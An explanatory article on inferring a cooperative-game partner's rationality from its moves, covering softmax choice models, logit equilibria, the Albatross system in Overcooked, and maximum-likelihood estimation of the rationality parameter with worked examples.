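# Estimating how rational a partner is from its actions, and choosing a response, in cooperative games

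## Cooperating with a partner who makes mistakes

Rationality estimation in cooperative games means inferring from a player's moves how reliably that player picks good actions. An agent working with a stranger can use the estimate to decide how much of a shared task to leave to the stranger. The subject takes its formula for choices that are better than random but imperfect from psychology and economics, and its test games and learning agents from reinforcement learning, where programs improve by trial and reward.

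*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) presents Albatross, the most complete system of this kind. Albatross observes its partner during a single episode (one run of the game from start to finish), estimates the partner's skill as a single number, and uses that number to help choose its own moves. The agent that estimates and responds is called the ego agent, and the other player is the partner. A mistake here means any action with a lower expected payoff than another action available to the player.

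### One shared score

In a common-payoff game, all players get the same payoff from any combination of actions a, so u_i(a) = u_j(a) for every pair of players i and j (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, *Multiagent Systems*, 2009). The textbook's example is two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both do well if they keep to the same side, and badly otherwise. The players have no conflicting interests, so their only difficulty is coordinating.

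A policy assigns a probability to each action open to a player. In a game with many steps it does so separately for every situation, or state, that can arise. The expected payoff of two policies π₁ and π₂ is the average payoff, weighted by how likely the policies make each pair of actions:

u(π₁, π₂) = Σ u(a₁, a₂) π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂)

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. A best response is a policy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and several policies may tie for that place. If every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out, a player who knew the others' policies would face an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker. In general no player knows them. An estimate of the partner's rationality is one way to fill in the missing policy.

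In an example game called joint-or-solo, the ego agent chooses between a joint job, which needs the partner's help, and a solo job. At the same time, the partner chooses to help or to idle. Both players receive the number in the cell for their pair of choices.

| | Partner helps | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent takes the joint job | 4 | 0 |
| Ego agent takes the solo job | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the partner helps. The joint job has an expected payoff of 4p, and the solo job has a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does. The joint job is therefore better only if 4p > 3, or p > 0.75.

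A perfect partner who expects the joint job always helps, and the pair earns 4. If the partner helps only half the time, the joint job earns 2 on average, less than the 3 the ego agent could secure alone. Even a partner who helps 70% of the time is not reliable enough, since the joint job then earns 2.8 on average. The joint job is therefore the best plan only with a sufficiently reliable partner, and how reliable the partner must be depends on the payoffs. Mahlau and colleagues analyse a similar game in which the safer action pays 1 with a cooperating partner and 2 with an uncooperative one, while the ambitious action still pays 4 or 0. In that game, the ambitious action is worth taking once the partner cooperates with a probability above 0.4.

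Assuming that a partner plays perfectly can be dangerous in a cooperative game, because the partner's mistakes also lower the agent's payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and picks the branch that guarantees it 3; the human opponent then errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent heads for the branch that contains the best joint outcome, worth 8, but the human takes the wrong turn and both receive 1, the lowest payoff in the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's error can only help an agent that assumes perfect play, because one side's loss is the other's gain.

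### Partners never met in training

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which one learning program controls all the players and improves them together. Such an agent gets little practice with much weaker partners, at least late in training. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play.

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a partner never met in training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) first stated the problem formally in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their version, separate designers build agents for a game they all know, without agreeing on a strategy, and the agents then play together once. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together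 by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Two strangers who each choose among the nine will match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The lever worth 0.9 is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out without prior agreement.

Strictly defined, zero-shot coordination leaves no time to learn about the partner during play. Hu and colleagues contrast it with ad hoc teamwork, where an agent learns its teammates' habits and abilities while playing with them. Rationality estimation falls somewhere between the two, because the ego agent starts with no data on the partner but updates its estimate move by move within the episode. Mahlau and colleagues still describe this as a zero-shot interaction.

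Cooperation with a stranger can fail even when the stranger makes no mistakes, as when two perfectly rational lever-pullers choose different levers. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause of failure with a button game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light an odd or an even bulb, depending on the pet, and Bob has to name the pet from the bulb. Bob could always succeed by checking whether the bulb is odd or even, but agents trained in self-play failed with new partners because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A poor joint score is therefore weak evidence about the partner's rationality, since the fault may lie with the ego agent. The partner's individual moves are better evidence, but interpreting them requires a model of how an imperfect player chooses.

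### The softmax choice rule

The usual model is the softmax rule. It gives each action a a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff u(a), after multiplying the payoff by a number τ:

P(a) = exp(τ u(a)) / Σ exp(τ u(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The multiplier τ is the rationality parameter. Suppose that a cook can do something worth 1, something nearly as good worth 0.8, or something useless worth 0. The rule then gives these probabilities:

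| Payoff of the action | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 45.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 37.4% | 26.8% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 16.8% | 0.5% |

At τ = 0, the partner chooses uniformly at random. As τ grows without limit, the rule approaches a best response. In between, the odds of one action against another are exp(τ × the difference in their payoffs), so as τ rises, mistakes that lose a lot of payoff become rare much faster than those that lose little. The cook with τ = 5 fails to choose the best action more than a quarter of the time and still earns 0.94 on average out of a possible 1. How often a partner errs and how much payoff it loses by erring are separate quantities, but the rule assumes a specific relationship between them, set by τ.

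Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the rule to the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, who built on experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. People answered less consistently when the difference was small. Luce's simplest formula made the probability of a choice proportional to its intensity. With payoffs in place of intensities, the formula doesn't work for negative payoffs, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes its predictions. Making the probability proportional to the exponential of the payoff fixes both problems.

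Softmax can also be derived from first principles. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for an agent that settles for an average payoff within some margin of the best. Softmax is the most random way such an agent could choose, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower rationality parameter. Mahlau and colleagues derive the same formula as the policy that maximises expected payoff plus 1/τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. These derivations make softmax a reasonable default, but they do not show that people or programs err in this pattern, and observed play may contradict it.

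In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other player does, so u(a) stands for an expected payoff, and a softmax over expected payoffs is a smooth best response. If all players play smooth best responses to one another, the result is a logit equilibrium, a special case of the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In Joint-or-solo, how often the partner helps depends on what it expects the ego agent to do as well as on its τ. If it expects the ego agent to take the joint job, helping is worth 4 and idling 0, so a higher τ makes helping more likely. If it expects the solo job, helping and idling are both worth 3, so the rule predicts that they are equally likely at every value of τ.

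### What the number means

The rationality parameter τ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs. The formula contains τ and u only as a product, so doubling every payoff and halving τ leaves each probability unchanged. If the cook's payoffs were 2, 1.6 and 0, a τ of 2.5 would produce the behaviour in the last column of the table. A τ of 5 may describe a careful player in one game and an erratic one in another.

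Researchers who try to learn what a person wants from the person's choices face this problem because they know neither the payoffs nor τ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that τ cannot be identified in that setting without a calibration reward, meaning a task whose payoffs the researcher knows. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues calibrate by first asking people to pursue a known goal and fitting τ to their answers. They also observe that many earlier papers leave τ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 and makes the person's assumed skill depend on the units of the reward. A cooperative game with a public score largely avoids this problem if the partner cares about the score.

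The names for the rationality parameter can also be confusing. Mahlau and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it is the inverse of a temperature in physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder. An agent at "temperature 0" plays at random in Albatross, whereas a softmax at temperature 0 in the physics convention always takes the best action. Goeree and colleagues write λ and call it precision. Jeon and colleagues write β, as do Ghosal and colleagues, who warn that other authors use α or the inverse, 1/β. Readers can identify the convention by checking whether an agent with the parameter set to zero plays at random or takes the best action.

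### Two cooks in one kitchen

Much of the experimental work uses Overcooked, a research benchmark that Carroll and colleagues made by simplifying the video game of the same name. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 steps, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivered soup earns a shared reward of 20 points, and an episode in the standard experiments lasts 400 steps. Either cook may do any task that the kitchen's layout lets them reach.

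The rules vary somewhat between studies. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses tomatoes, for instance. Whether cooks can start a pot with ingredients missing has more effect on scores. Mahlau and colleagues report that a newer release allows this, which produces a worthless soup, and that earlier releases, which did not allow it, were vastly easier to solve. Mahlau and colleagues did not allow it either.

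Most actions in the kitchen earn no points immediately. Picking up an onion is valuable only because it may lead to a soup many steps later, so u(a) must be the expected future score after the action, which depends on what both cooks do later.

Mahlau and colleagues illustrate how Albatross uses the estimate with a scene in which a soup is ready and the partner has a shorter path to a serving counter than Albatross does. A rational partner would fetch a dish and deliver the soup. When the estimate is τ = 10, the top of the range used in training, Albatross leaves the soup to the partner, goes for an onion and begins the next soup in the other pot. When the estimate is τ = 0 in the same scene, Albatross fetches a dish, collects the soup and serves it.

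The cook's choice resembles joint-or-solo. Starting the next soup is the joint option, which works better if the partner delivers the finished one. Serving the finished soup alone is slower but safer. The resemblance is loose because a cook who sees the partner dawdle can turn back after a few steps and lose little time.

Carroll and colleagues describe a much smaller mistake by the partner. A human cook stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. In this layout the human is better placed to fill pots and the agent to deliver soups, so the human should add the onion and leave the soup to the agent. Instead, the human goes for a dish. An agent that expects optimal play assumes the human will turn back for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both cooks are now fetching a dish for the same soup, and nobody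 is filling the pot. The human's choice was only slightly worse than the best one, and under the softmax rule even a fairly capable partner sometimes makes mistakes of this size.

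## Predicting play at every level of rationality

Predicting how a partner with a given τ will act requires an assumption about what that partner expects the other player to do. Albatross assumes the players are in a logit equilibrium. Its proxy model, a neural network, learns to approximate this equilibrium in every state of the game and for every τ between 0 and 10.

### The logit equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, all players play smooth best responses to one another, so each player correctly expects the others' choice probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one always exists.

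The entropy derivation of softmax takes only a few lines. For fixed expectations about the others, the player picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) u(a) + (1/τ) H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

H is the entropy. To find the maximum, add a multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

u(a) − (1/τ)(ln π(a) + 1) − μ = 0

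Rearranging gives ln π(a) = τ u(a) − τμ − 1. The last two terms are the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(τ u(a)). Mahlau and colleagues omit the minus sign in their definition of H, although their proof uses the correct sign. Without the minus sign, the extra term would reward concentrated policies, and the solution would always pick a single action.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, write the entropy term as a penalty on concentrated policies. They also recall that the same formula, softmax, results if the player adds a random error to each payoff and takes the action that then looks best, provided the errors are independent and follow the extreme value distribution. They show that, among rules that weight each action by an increasing function of its own payoff, only exponential weights fit either account.

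### Solving joint-or-solo

In joint-or-solo, let p be the probability that the partner helps and q the probability that the player in the ego agent's seat takes the joint job. Helping earns the partner 4q + 3(1 − q) on average and idling earns 3(1 − q), a difference of 4q. For the other player, the joint job earns 4p and the solo job 3, a difference of 4p − 3. With two actions, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is τ times the payoff difference. The logit equilibrium is therefore a solution of

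p = σ(4τq) and q = σ(τ(4p − 3))

Both players have the same τ here, so q describes an equally error-prone player in the ego agent's seat, and not the ego agent itself. Solving the pair of equations numerically gives:

| τ | Partner helps (p) | Other player takes the joint job (q) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 2.71 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
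| 1 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 3.88 |

At the threshold of p = 0.75, the two jobs have the same expected payoff, so q = σ(0) = 0.5. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.75 = σ(2τ), so 2τ = ln 3 and τ = ½ ln 3, about 0.55. A partner certain that the other player would take the joint job would reach the same reliability at τ = ¼ ln 3, about 0.27. Doubt about the other player's choice makes helping less attractive, so the partner needs twice the τ to help as often.

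Some of these predictions do not depend on the exponential formula. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call the logit form "somewhat arbitrary" and study a wider family of rules. The main requirements are that actions with higher payoffs are more likely and that raising an action's payoff raises its probability. Under any such rule, the partner in joint-or-solo helps more than half the time, because helping has the higher expected payoff whenever the other player might take the joint job. The other player also takes the joint job exactly half the time when p = 0.75. The exponential formula determines only the value of τ at which the players reach this point.

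### Computing it by stochastic fictitious play

In fictitious play, an old model of learning in games, each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the other's past play. Best responses jump from one action to another when beliefs change slightly, so behaviour may never settle. Stochastic fictitious play replaces the best response with a smooth best response (SBR). Mahlau and colleagues use it as a solver. All players start from uniformly random policies, and at iteration t each policy moves part of the way towards the smooth best response to the others:

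new π = old π + α_t (SBR − old π)

The step size α_t has to shrink. In joint-or-solo at τ = 10, with both players updating at once, full steps (α = 1) and shrinking steps (α = 1/t) produce these values of p and q:

| Iteration | Full steps: p, q | Shrinking steps: p, q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.50 |
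| 4 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.62 |

With full steps, each player responds to the policy the other has just abandoned. The partner starts helping because the joint job looked likely, while the other player drops the joint job because help looked unlikely. They then switch roles, and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps average out these swings, and both probabilities rise towards 1. At low τ the players don't cycle, because a smooth best response then changes little when the other player's policy changes. Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that simple iteration converges when τ is small enough, but isn't guaranteed to converge in general.

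The steps must not shrink too fast either. The standard conditions are that α_t tends to zero and that the steps have an infinite sum, which lets the process move any distance from a bad start. A step of 1/t satisfies both, but the influence of early guesses fades slowly. In the example, p and q reach about 0.997 and 0.990 after 150 iterations, while both are above 0.999 at the equilibrium. Mahlau and colleagues compared four schedules on 100,000 random two-player games with six actions each. The best one used a step of 1 once, ½ twice, ⅓ three times and so on. Albatross runs 150 iterations with this schedule each time it computes an equilibrium.

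Mahlau and colleagues write that these two conditions guarantee convergence, which is too strong for games in general. Hofbauer and Sandholm point to games in which stochastic fictitious play never settles, including a three-player version of matching pennies. They do prove convergence for common-payoff games, given sufficiently smooth noise. Their proof uses the quantity

F = expected payoff + (1/τ) × (sum of the players' entropies)

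In a common-payoff game, F rises along the average path of the process until the policies stop changing. The logit equilibria are the stationary points of F, and under a further regularity condition the process ends at a local maximum of F. Cooperative games therefore suit this solver, although a local maximum may not be the best equilibrium.

### Several equilibria at high τ

F also explains why the number of equilibria depends on τ. When τ is small, the entropy term dominates F. Entropy has a single peak, at uniformly random play, so F has a single peak nearby. When τ is large, the payoffs dominate, and F can have a peak for each way of coordinating from which no player would want to deviate on their own.

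Joint-or-solo has one equilibrium up to a τ of about 5.9 and three above that. In the first, at τ = 10, the partner almost always helps and the other player almost always takes the joint job, for a score of about 4. In the second, the other player almost always works alone, so the partner's choice hardly matters and the partner helps half the time, for a score of about 3. The third, with p near 0.65 and q near 0.015, is unstable. A solver that starts from uniform play finds the joint-job equilibrium, as the table of iterations suggests. If it starts with the other player always working alone, it stays at the lower-scoring equilibrium.

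The standard way to choose among the equilibria in game theory is to follow the path of equilibria that starts from random play at τ = 0, known as the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in almost all games, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium as τ grows. Bland and Turocy describe how to follow it by raising τ gradually. Friedman and Mauersberger work out where it ends in a large class of two-player, two-action coordination games, and find that the result also holds for noise rules other than softmax. Albatross instead solves each game directly at the τ it needs. Uniform play is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't guarantee that the solver ends on the branch.

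Symmetric games are difficult for both methods. In an example from Mahlau et al., two players each choose one of two actions and receive +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Random play is an equilibrium at every τ, because neither action is better against a random partner. For τ above 1, there are two more equilibria, one for each action the players could agree on. A solver that starts from exactly uniform play stays there, so even at τ = 10 it would predict that two highly rational players match half the time.

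In a trained system, small errors in the network's payoff estimates can break such ties. The proxy model then generates, and learns from, more experience of whichever convention it has come to favour. In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks share a single loop of floor and have to agree which way round to walk. Either direction works, but a proxy model that has settled on one will classify steps in the other as mistakes. Nothing during training shows that the model has made this choice. Mahlau and colleagues accept this and define rational play relative to the equilibrium their proxy model has learned.

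### How Albatross trains the proxy model

Solving a 400-step game exactly for every τ is infeasible, so Albatross learns an approximation. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play. As in AlphaZero, a neural network estimates a policy and a value (the expected future reward) for each state, and a search produces better estimates for the network to learn from. In the proxy model, the network also receives τ as an input, so one network works for all values of τ.

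At the start of each training episode, Albatross draws a τ between 0 and 10 and gives it to all players until the episode ends. At every step it then does the following:

1. It simulates every combination of the players' actions, up to a fixed depth. In Overcooked the depth is one step, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations.
2. The network estimates the value of each resulting state for the current τ. These values fill a payoff table with a row for each action of one cook and a column for each action of the other.
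3. Stochastic fictitious play solves the table for its logit equilibrium at that τ. In a deeper search, the expected payoff of this equilibrium becomes the value of the state above it, and the process repeats up to the current state.
4. Albatross stores the equilibrium policy and value together with τ, and the players move. Half the time they sample from the equilibrium policy, and otherwise from an exploratory rule.

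The network learns to reproduce the stored policies and values, without human data at any stage. As intended, the trained model's policy is close to uniform over the six actions at τ = 0, and it earns nothing in self-play. At higher τ, its policy is less random and it scores more.

Mahlau and colleagues chose logit equilibria for the search partly because they make steadier training targets than Nash equilibria. If two actions are worth 1.00 and 1.01, a best response puts all its probability on the second, and an error of 0.02 in the estimates can reverse the choice. A softmax with τ = 5 gives the second action a probability of 51%, and the same error barely changes it. Battlesnake is a grid game in which snakes try to outlive one another. In a position with two equally good moves, the Nash probability of one of them swung between 0 and 1 as the network trained, while the logit probability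 moved much less. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) proves this kind of stability for a related equilibrium whose players are also averse to risk. Its uniqueness result depends on both noise and risk aversion, so it doesn't remove the multiple equilibria of a plain logit model at τ = 10.

Albatross draws values of τ near 0 and near 10 more often than those in the middle, because neural networks tend to be less accurate at the edges of their input range. Mahlau and colleagues tested this on a small two-player version of Battlesnake for which they could compute the exact logit equilibrium. The biased sampling gave lower errors than uniform sampling over most of the range, most clearly near τ = 0. That game is zero-sum, so it has only one logit equilibrium at each τ. The test therefore measures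 how well the network fits a known target, but not which equilibrium it would select in a cooperative game.

### What a given τ means over many steps

The values in the payoff table assume the players will keep making mistakes at the same rate. Picking up an onion is worth less to a pair with a low τ because they are less likely to turn it into a soup. A low τ therefore makes the proxy's play more random both by weakening its response to payoff differences and by shrinking those differences.

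*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) introduced this treatment of games with several moves, in which a player errs separately at each decision. Predictions can therefore depend on how a game divides a choice into moves, even if the division makes no strategic difference. Overcooked divides a trip across the kitchen into many single steps, and under the softmax rule the cook can err at each one.

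How much these errors reduce the expected reward depends on how far away the reward is. In Overcooked, Albatross multiplies a future reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. If only one soup worth 20 points is counted, a cook who is 10 steps from delivering it has an expected reward of about 7.0 and loses about 0.7 by wasting a step. At τ = 10, the odds of making progress rather than wasting the step are then about 1,000 to 1. At 40 steps from delivery, the soup is worth about 0.3 and a wasted step loses only 0.03, so the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. If the network's payoffs are in points, even the most rational version of the proxy should waste many steps early in the making of a soup, and would be less consistent than a person who makes steady progress from the first onion.

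The logit equilibrium also assumes that each player thinks the other has the same τ. A weak partner in the proxy model therefore plans for a weak teammate, even though the ego agent may be very good. Mahlau and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a stranger has had no chance to learn the ego agent's policy. The assumption is less plausible late in an episode, when the partner has watched the ego agent for hundreds of steps. Albatross trains its response model, the policy that reacts to the estimated τ, against these proxy policies, so the response model relies on the same assumption.

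### Costs

Searching every joint action is the most computationally demanding part. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions per step, but four cooks would have 1,296, or about 1.7 million combinations over two steps. Mahlau and colleagues warn that the search yields little improvement once it can cover only a fraction of the possibilities. They report that training for Overcooked took 48 hours in total on two graphics cards.

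The search also needs a simulator that returns the next state for any joint action. This rules out games whose rules the agent doesn't know, as well as Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that doesn't support planning. Mahlau and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment instead, as AlphaZero's successor MuZero does. Errors in such a model would affect the payoffs from which the proxy predicts the partner's mistakes.

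### Other scales of competence

A softmax proxy represents a player who usually avoids mistakes that lose a lot of reward but often makes mistakes that lose little. Other ways of building weaker and stronger partners produce different mistakes.

One way to model a weaker player is to limit how far a program searches before it moves. Mahlau and colleagues do this for their Battlesnake opponents, which run a tree search with a hand-written measure of how much of the board each snake controls, and play better with more search iterations. Such a program can handle immediate dangers perfectly but overlook a trap several moves away and lose the game. A softmax player with τ high enough to avoid small mistakes would rarely make such a serious one. However, a search limit is poor at representing careless slips, because even a short search will find a reward one step away.

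Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different points in its training, provide another scale. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* uses checkpoints from several self-play runs as training partners. An early checkpoint may have learned to carry onions but not to deliver soup, and this gap remains however much the delivery is worth. That resembles a human beginner better than independent random errors do. But checkpoints also carry the conventions of the run that produced them, and the scale has only as many levels as there are checkpoints.

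PECAN, a 2023 system that Mahlau and colleagues use as a baseline in Overcooked, sorts a population of such partners into three groups by their self-play scores, then classifies a new partner as low, medium or high in skill. The groups can contain a variety of mistakes that a single τ cannot represent. However, a self-play score measures how well an agent works with itself, so two agents with equal scores may fail in quite different ways. An agent with an unusual convention can also rank as highly skilled while being hard for anyone else to work with.

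A further option is to anchor the softmax to imitated human play. Instead of rewarding entropy, the objective penalises distance from a policy π_h that imitates people. Measuring that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_h(a)), and solving as before gives

π(a) ∝ π_h(a) exp(τ u(a))

Programs for the board game Diplomacy have used policies of this form. If π_h is uniform, the formula is the ordinary softmax. Otherwise, τ = 0 means typical human play, and a higher τ gives payoffs more weight. In the earlier example, the cook's actions are worth 1, 0.8 and 0. If people choose them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, the anchored policy at τ = 5 takes the best action 25% of the time and the habitual one 75%. The best action becomes the most likely only when τ exceeds 10.4. An ordinary softmax with positive τ always makes the best action the most likely, so it cannot represent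 a habit of choosing the second-best.

The anchored scale depends on the quality of the human data. It cannot represent a partner who plays at random unless τ can be negative or the recorded people played at random. An action with zero probability under π_h has zero probability at every τ. The data can also contain artefacts. Mahlau and colleagues found that 58% of the actions in the standard Overcooked recordings are "do nothing", and suspect that the game ran too fast for the participants. A policy anchored to those recordings would model standing still as a human habit, whereas the softmax proxy would model it as a mistake wherever it wastes time.

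## Estimating the rationality parameter by maximum likelihood

The proxy model predicts how a partner with a known τ will act. Albatross estimates an unknown τ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the τ that makes the partner's observed moves most likely under this model.

### The likelihood

At each step k, the estimator needs the partner's action a_k and the payoff u_k(b) of every action b that the partner could have taken. The softmax rule then gives the probability of the observed action at any τ. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood:

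l(τ) = Σ_k [ τ u_k(a_k) − ln Σ_b exp(τ u_k(b)) ]

Mahlau and colleagues take this formula from Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, who fit softmax models to human decisions. Its derivative is easier to interpret:

l′(τ) = Σ_k [ u_k(a_k) − ū_k(τ) ]

Here ū_k(τ) is the average payoff that a softmax player with parameter τ would get at step k. The derivative is therefore the total payoff the partner obtained minus the total expected at τ. If it is positive, the partner did better than a player with that τ would on average, so the estimate should be higher. At the maximum the two totals are equal.

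Suppose the cook, whose actions are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, makes ten choices, picking the best action six times, the second-best three times and the useless one once. These choices are worth 8.4 in total, or 0.84 on average. A softmax cook's expected average is 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.94 at τ = 5. It matches the observed 0.84 when τ is about 1.85, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ.

A cook who picks the best action twice and the second-best eight times also totals 8.4 and gets the same estimate, because the partner's choices affect the estimate only through their total payoff. At τ = 1.85, softmax predicts 54% best, 37% second-best and 9% useless actions, which describes the first cook fairly well and the second badly.

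### Finding the maximum

When τ changes, the softmax probability P(b) changes at the rate P(b)(u(b) − ū). The average payoff ū therefore changes at the rate Σ P(b) u(b)(u(b) − ū), which is the variance of the payoff under the softmax rule. Applying this at every step gives the second derivative of the log-likelihood:

l″(τ) = −Σ_k Var_k(τ)

A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave and has no lower peaks where a search could stop. If at least one decision had unequal payoffs, it has at most one maximum. Mahlau and colleagues prove the same result by writing the variance as a sum of squared payoff differences between pairs of actions. Their printed proof drops the softmax weights on these squares partway through, but the conclusion holds because the weights are positive.

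The proof treats the payoffs as fixed, but in the proxy model they depend on τ, because error-prone players earn less later. If the estimator recomputed the payoffs for each τ it tried, the log-likelihood might no longer be concave.

Albatross finds the maximum by bisection. It starts with the allowed range of τ, computes the derivative at the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the derivative is positive and the lower half otherwise. For the cook who averaged 0.84, the first steps are:

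| Range of τ | Midpoint | Average payoff expected there | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 0.942 | Lower |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 0.880 | Lower |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.786 | Upper |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | 1.875 | 0.842 | Lower |

Each step halves the range, so ten steps reduce it to a width of about 0.01.

### The reference policy

To score a move, the estimator needs a reference policy, which is an assumption about what the partner expected the other players to do. Albatross uses the proxy model's policy at τ = 10, the highest value in training, so a move counts as good if it works well alongside a highly rational teammate.

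The reference policy also determines which equilibrium counts as rational. In the game from Mahlau and colleagues, the ambitious action yields 4 or 0 and the safer one yields 1 or 2. At high τ, the proxy plays the ambitious action, so the partner gets 4 by cooperating and 0 by not cooperating. A partner who never cooperates therefore gets the lowest possible estimate, the same as a partner who acts at random. But the safer action and non-cooperation also form a Nash equilibrium, worth 2 to each player, so a partner who doesn't cooperate because it expects the safer action is playing a best response.

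A poor choice of reference can also make the partner's moves uninformative about τ. If the reference in joint-or-solo were the solo job, helping and idling would both be worth 3, so the partner's moves would be equally likely under every τ. Even a sensible reference may conflict with the proxy model, which assumes that a weak partner expects a weak teammate, and this conflict affects the response.

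Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, show how much an estimate can depend on assumed payoffs. They fitted the same parameter to language models playing several games, including one in which players bluff about a hidden number. For the bluffing game, they used payoffs from an earlier description, which differed from those in the game the models played, and a fixed rule for what each model believed about its opponent. They therefore treat the fitted value as a summary of how sharply a model's choices follow the assumed payoffs, rather than as a measure of its rationality.

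### Twenty moves in joint-or-solo

With the joint job as the reference, helping is worth 4 and idling 0, so the partner helps with probability p = σ(4τ). After h helps and i idles, the derivative of the log-likelihood is 4h − 4(h + i)σ(4τ). Setting it to zero gives σ(4τ) = h/(h + i), and therefore

estimate of τ = ¼ ln(h/i)

For 16 helps and 4 idles, the estimate is ¼ ln 4, or about 0.35. Mahlau and colleagues list estimates of 0, 0.17 and 0.27 for successive rounds of their matrix game, where the payoff gap is also 4. The formula gives these values for one, two and three cooperative moves, each combined with one uncooperative move.

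The estimate is more precise when the log-likelihood curves more sharply at its peak. The Fisher information measures this curvature as the expected value of −l″(τ), which for softmax is the variance of the payoff. A payoff of 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of 16p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the information is 2.56 per move, or 51.2 for 20 moves. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information, or about 0.14.

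An approximate 95% interval for τ extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.07 to 0.62. Using p = σ(4τ), that interval corresponds to a chance of help between 0.57 and 0.92. The ego agent should take the joint job only if the chance of help is above 0.75, so 20 moves aren't enough to say with confidence which job is better.

The number of moves needed depends on how far the partner is from the threshold. If the observed frequency of help equals the true one, the interval excludes 0.75 after roughly this many moves:

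| Partner's chance of helping | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 65% | 73 |
| 80% | 290 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 24 |

The last figure is particularly rough, because the normal approximation works poorly when only one idle is expected. The ego agent can choose a job before the interval excludes the threshold, because the two jobs have almost the same average reward when the partner is near the threshold. At a chance of 80%, the joint job averages 3.2 and the solo job 3.

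### Which moves carry information

A move is informative if the partner's options had different payoffs. When all the options are tied, the variance is zero and the move has no effect on the estimate. Reverdy and Leonard give the example of a record containing only such ties, from which the parameter cannot be identified.

A choice between two actions whose payoffs differ by g carries information g²p(1 − p) about τ, where p = σ(τg) is the chance of choosing the better one. In the earlier Overcooked calculation, a cook 10 steps from delivering a soup loses about 0.7 by wasting a step, while a cook 40 steps away loses about 0.03. If each step is a choice between making progress and wasting time, and τ = 1, the step nearer delivery carries about 500 times as much information. Most of the evidence about a cook's rationality may therefore come from a few steps late in making a soup.

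A choice between two options gives less information about τ when the gap in value between them, g, is so large that the partner almost always chooses the better one. The information is highest when τg is about 2.4, where the partner makes the worse choice about 8% of the time. Even if every decision had this gap, the standard error after n two-way choices would be about 1.5τ/√n, which is about a third of τ after 20 moves.

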